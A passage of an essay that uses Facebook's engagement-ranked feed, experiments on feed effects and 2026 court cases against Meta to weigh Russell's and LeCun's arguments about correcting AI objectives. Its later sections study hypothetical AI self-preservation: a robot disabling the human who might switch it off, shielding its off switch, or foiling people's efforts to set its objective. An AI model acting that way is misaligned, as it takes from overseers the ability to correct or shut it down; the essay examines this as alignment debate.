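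The Stanford study was observational and did not test whether anyone's values had changed. Like the Twitter audit, it concerns clicks that people don't value. A myopic system that counts an angry reply as a success will show more posts that make people angry, so planning isn't needed to explain the findings.

### Experiments on people's views

To test whether feeds change people, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The users saw substantially different political content and engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarization or political attitudes. The experiment only tested what happens when people who are used to an algorithmic feed lose it, which limits how much the result counts against Russell's claim.

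Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Like Guess and colleagues, they found no political effect when people gave up the algorithm. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. About 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not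 measurably change.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users started following them. The share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher, so switching off the algorithm would not have removed its influence. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect. But people had chosen their original feed settings, and the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

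The result is relevant to both informing and preference shift, which are difficult to separate. Someone who follows a conservative activist after seeing a few posts may have discovered someone they would always have liked, or may have come to like them through exposure. The change in opinions suggests that discovery wasn't the only effect. Nothing in the experiment shows that X's algorithm chose the posts because they would change people. Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological one, which myopic ranking would also produce.

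*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Science* in 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a feed can quickly change how people feel. It reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After three days with an unaltered feed, a browser extension began reordering some participants' feeds. A language model had scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for one group and added more such posts for another.

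After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in America. About three quarters of participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

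The feed made people colder towards their opponents, but this is not a change in their tastes in posts, so the experiment bears on preference shift only indirectly. It does count against the idea that people are too hard to change. But Russell's mechanism also requires the change to increase engagement, and Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that it did. Neither group differed significantly from its controls in time spent, visits, reposts or likes. Hostile political posts did not get more engagement than milder political ones. A week may be too short for a planner's reward to show up, and the researchers say a larger study might find a small difference.

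## What does a corrected objective show about more powerful AI?

Facebook changed its feed's objective, but the new objective had its own faults. Russell and LeCun each used this history to support a conclusion about machines far more capable than a feed.

Russell's argument, laid out in steps, is:

1. Facebook's engineers and managers were competent.
2. They gave a system that reached billions of people the objective of maximizing clicks and time spent.
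3. That objective was wrong, and Facebook in effect admitted this by dropping it.
4. So competent people can give a very powerful system the wrong objective.
5. If people go on building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and make them more capable, such mistakes will do more damage.

LeCun's argument is:

1. Nobody can foresee every side effect of an objective.
2. People can change the objective when bad effects appear.
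3. Facebook did so.
4. Machines will be easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly.
5. So a badly chosen objective need not lead to catastrophe.

Most of this is compatible. The dispute is over whether people could still make the correction if the machine were much more capable.

### What the "QED" proved

Russell's "QED" responded to a misquotation of LeCun. LeCun's actual sentence, in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, covered only super-intelligent machines with open-ended objectives and no safeguards. The feed's objective was arguably open-ended, since there is always another click. But the feed wasn't super-intelligent, as Russell granted, and it had some safeguards, such as Facebook's early measures against clickbait. So the feed isn't a counterexample to what LeCun wrote,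 and "QED" was too strong.

LeCun had also written that designers would be "rather incompetent" if they had no way to add terms to the objective after unforeseen bad behaviour. Facebook was able to add such terms and did so.

The example is a stronger objection to LeCun's comparison with brakes. Carmakers know before they build a car that it will have to stop. Facebook's staff had years of experience with clickbait when they designed MSI, but they didn't foresee how much it would reward political attacks. If designers often learn which safeguard they needed only after the harm has happened, a lot depends on how well people correct mistakes.

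### Who noticed, and who could act

LeCun didn't say who must update an objective when bad effects emerge.

Facebook employees noticed problems early. Besides the memos about MSI, witnesses in a New Mexico trial described an internal report from 2018 that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". In a company document from June 2019, staff reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who seek out children to abuse) were teenagers. The public learned most of this years later, from leaks and lawsuits. One reader of the repost concluded from the debate that subtle alignment problems are most of the danger, because people would notice the obvious ones. Facebook's staff noticed some fairly subtle problems too, but they usually couldn't order a change. Zuckerberg could, but he was unwilling to give up much MSI.

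New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 to force changes from outside the company. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, with penalties of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. On 6 August Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

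Biedscheid found that Meta optimizes its recommendation algorithms for engagement and time spent, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's testimony that the company had moved on to other metrics in 2017. He also found that Meta could design the algorithms differently. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could optimize for educational goals, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods. That second finding supports LeCun's technical point that engineers can give a feed a new objective.

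But Biedscheid refused to order any change to the algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought granting them would interfere with Meta's business as severely as putting a factory into receivership. He also thought it would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He left infinite scroll and autoplay to legislatures and the executive, partly because Meta's rivals use them too and he had no power over those companies.

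He did impose several rules that a court can easily check. Meta must stop most push notifications to minors at night and during school hours, hide like counts from them by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. The feed can still rank posts by engagement throughout those 90 hours, which come to about three hours a day.

Meta said it would appeal. The order's five-year term pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026).

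A larger case ended sooner, when Meta settled claims by 47 states on 26 August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland and before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Under the terms listed in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, accept an independent auditor, and limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit. Minors will also be able to choose a feed without personalization. The office described the settlement as proposed, but according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the federal judge approved the $17.1 billion deal with 29 states the same day. Meta has little reason to appeal, since it agreed to the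 deal.

The feed without personalization comes closest to correcting the objective, because a teenager who chooses it no longer gets a feed ranked by engagement. But it is optional, and none of the terms the office lists changes the ordinary feed's objective.

The daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta would evidently accept a one-hour limit, but not while its competitors had none. Biedscheid also worried about restricting only one company. A company can know about a harm and how to reduce it, yet not act because its users might go elsewhere. Regulators can address that problem better than a court with one defendant, and some are trying. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the European Commission preliminarily found in July 2026 that Instagram and Facebook break EU law through addictive design, and named recommender systems among the causes.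 It also reports that a federal judge in California ruled on 5 August, the day before Biedscheid's order, that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, one of Biedscheid's reasons for leaving the algorithms alone will become much weaker.

### Can a court put a price on the harm?

Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to a factory, the posts and advertisements to its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to its pollution. He took the comparison from Meta's lawyers, who had argued that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but may not close it. According to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, the ruling classifies the way some of Meta's platforms operate as a toxic emission.

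Russell's remarks on externalities had used pollution as a contrast, because he thought changes to people's beliefs and preferences much harder to price.

The New Mexico case partly supports this. Biedscheid was able to put a price on treatment. He started from the state's cost estimate, cut the period from 15 years to five, and reduced the total because other companies share the blame. He also accepted an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, that 21 percent of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That estimate is disputed, since Meta's experts said that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm.

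Ranking was harder to deal with. The state wanted a monitor to oversee child safety, and Biedscheid refused because the monitor would have had to decide which pollutants to test for and what level of each was acceptable. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, described a related difficulty in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). She said that testing one design feature at a time will produce weaker evidence because the features affect children in combination. But the free speech problem would have remained even with perfect measurements, and the case wasn't about preference shift, the harm that Russell thought hardest to put a value on.

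The $567 million also differs from a pollution tax because Meta owes the same amount whatever its feed maximizes next year, whereas a factory taxed by the tonne saves money when it pollutes less. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*, put Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. If ranking by engagement accounted for 2 percent of that, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be worth $1.2 billion a year. The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, which is less than that hypothetical yearly gain and under six days of Meta's total profit.

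Fear of the next lawsuit could still change Meta's behaviour. In October New Mexico won a $25 billion penalty against the company in a separate case about user data. But Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

### A problem with AI or with companies?

LeCun could say that the litigation supports his view that the problem is one of law and economics. Engineers could have given the feed another objective at any time, but a slow legal system and a business that earned money from engagement delayed them.

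If a corporation is a fixed-objective maximizer, as Russell held, the same problem appears at the level of the company. He argued that fossil fuel companies had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had run a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race". He wrote that they won in the real world despite losing the academic argument.

Meta's conduct in court fits this description fairly well. In July it appealed a Los Angeles verdict over social media addiction, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and it promised to appeal in New Mexico. It settled with the other states only after a trial had begun. But "fixed" is misleading here, because laws and lawsuits change which actions are profitable. A company that cares only about money will still accept time limits if refusing them costs more. LeCun thinks society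 corrects large organizations this way, and in this case it worked to some extent, eight years after the "addictive-like" report.

I still think Russell has the stronger argument here, even if his picture of corporations is too simple. LeCun's objection correctly identifies the obstacle, but it doesn't support his optimism about AI. Companies will build and own many of the powerful systems he had in mind, and being able to rewrite a machine's objective helps only if the people in charge want to. LeCun acknowledged in the thread that society sometimes fails to correct corporations and governments, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. Bengio suggested penalizing companies that hurt the common good even when they break no explicit law, and preventing any person, company or AI from gaining too much power.

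### Why the feed did not resist

The resistance to correcting Facebook's feed came from people and their incentives, not from the ranking system. The system ordered posts and had no way to stop engineers from changing the points used to rank them. When engineers changed the points, it ranked posts by the new totals.

The robot in Russell's coffee example can prevent a human from switching it off. Suppose it earns 1 point for fetching the coffee, and there is a 1 percent chance that a human will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button that switches off the human, so it presses the button. It would do the same for any chance above zero.

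LeCun proposed adding a simple term to the objective. A penalty of 0.5 for switching off a human would reduce the reward for pressing the button to 0.5, and the robot would leave it alone. That works for the action the designers thought of. Zador, who was arguing on LeCun's side, then mentioned that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The penalty doesn't cover this action because it harms nobody, so the robot's expected reward goes back to 1. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid.

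The feed had no means of refusing correction, which is the biggest difference between it and the machines that worried Russell. The case shows that able designers overlook things, but it can't show whether a more capable machine would obstruct the repair. For the same reason, it doesn't support LeCun on the idea that such a machine would accept correction.

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove results about power-seeking in the summer of 2019, later described the wider debate as very confused. Turner thought the participants should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about what the machine's objective might be, then asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that training would produce power-seeking. Without this, Russell could describe a toy world in which the robot's best strategy is to disable the human, Zador could answer that such solutions are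 rare, and both could be right. Turner's criticism seems fair, and it also explains why the feed provides so little evidence about resistance, since the feed had no option to resist its engineers.

### How much time there is to react

Even a machine that never resists correction could do serious damage before anyone corrects it. Bengio argued that when only weak humans pursued badly chosen goals, the damage was limited and local. Smarter agents can more easily exploit the gap between their objective and what people want, and more powerful ones do more harm by doing so. People then have less warning and less time to respond.

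Facebook had about three and a half years between switching to MSI and announcing broader tests on political content. Most of that time passed after staff had noticed the problem, so faster engineering would have shortened the delay only slightly. A company that responded this slowly to a system capable of irreversible harm within months would act far too late.

Bengio also thought the two sides might be demanding different levels of safety. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. The number was only an illustration, but if developers built 100 systems, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being fixable, there would be about a 9.5 percent chance that at least one couldn't be fixed.

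### Two remedies

LeCun's remedy was the updatable, partly trainable objective from his list. For a feed, this might mean that users or safety staff mark bad recommendations and the system learns to score similar ones lower. Bengio suggested that an AI might be clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that people could build an equally powerful AI to set that objective. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, for example, and a second network (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real ones.

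Bengio questioned the comparison, writing that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased and that training a generator against a discriminator that has stopped learning doesn't work, because the generator ends up producing only one kind of output. A learned objective is therefore another proxy, and a stronger optimizer will be better at finding its errors. The handlers would have to keep correcting it, so it again matters whether they want to.

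Russell wanted machines that are uncertain about the objective and "minimally invasive", meaning that they leave alone parts of the world whose value is unclear. Such uncertainty could help in the small feed from the beginning, where the teaser has a 12 percent chance of a click and the cousin's note has a 5 percent chance. Suppose the system also estimates a 30 percent chance that the user would value the teaser after clicking it, and a 90 percent chance for the note. The teaser then scores 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 and the note 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the system puts the note on top. If the system were unsure of the 30 percent estimate, it would also have a reason to ask the user.

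The 30 percent is hard to estimate. If the system relies mainly on clicks, it could become confident in the same mistake as before, and surveys are imperfect too. Minimal interference is also hard to define for a feed. Any order of posts, including a chronological one, affects what people read and may affect what they come to like, so someone has to choose which influence counts as leaving the user alone. Carroll and Russell's simulation, which penalized preference shifts, required such a choice.

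The two proposals could work together. LeCun's requires a machine that lets people update its objective, and Russell's is meant to give the machine a reason to let them, by making it uncertain about that objective.
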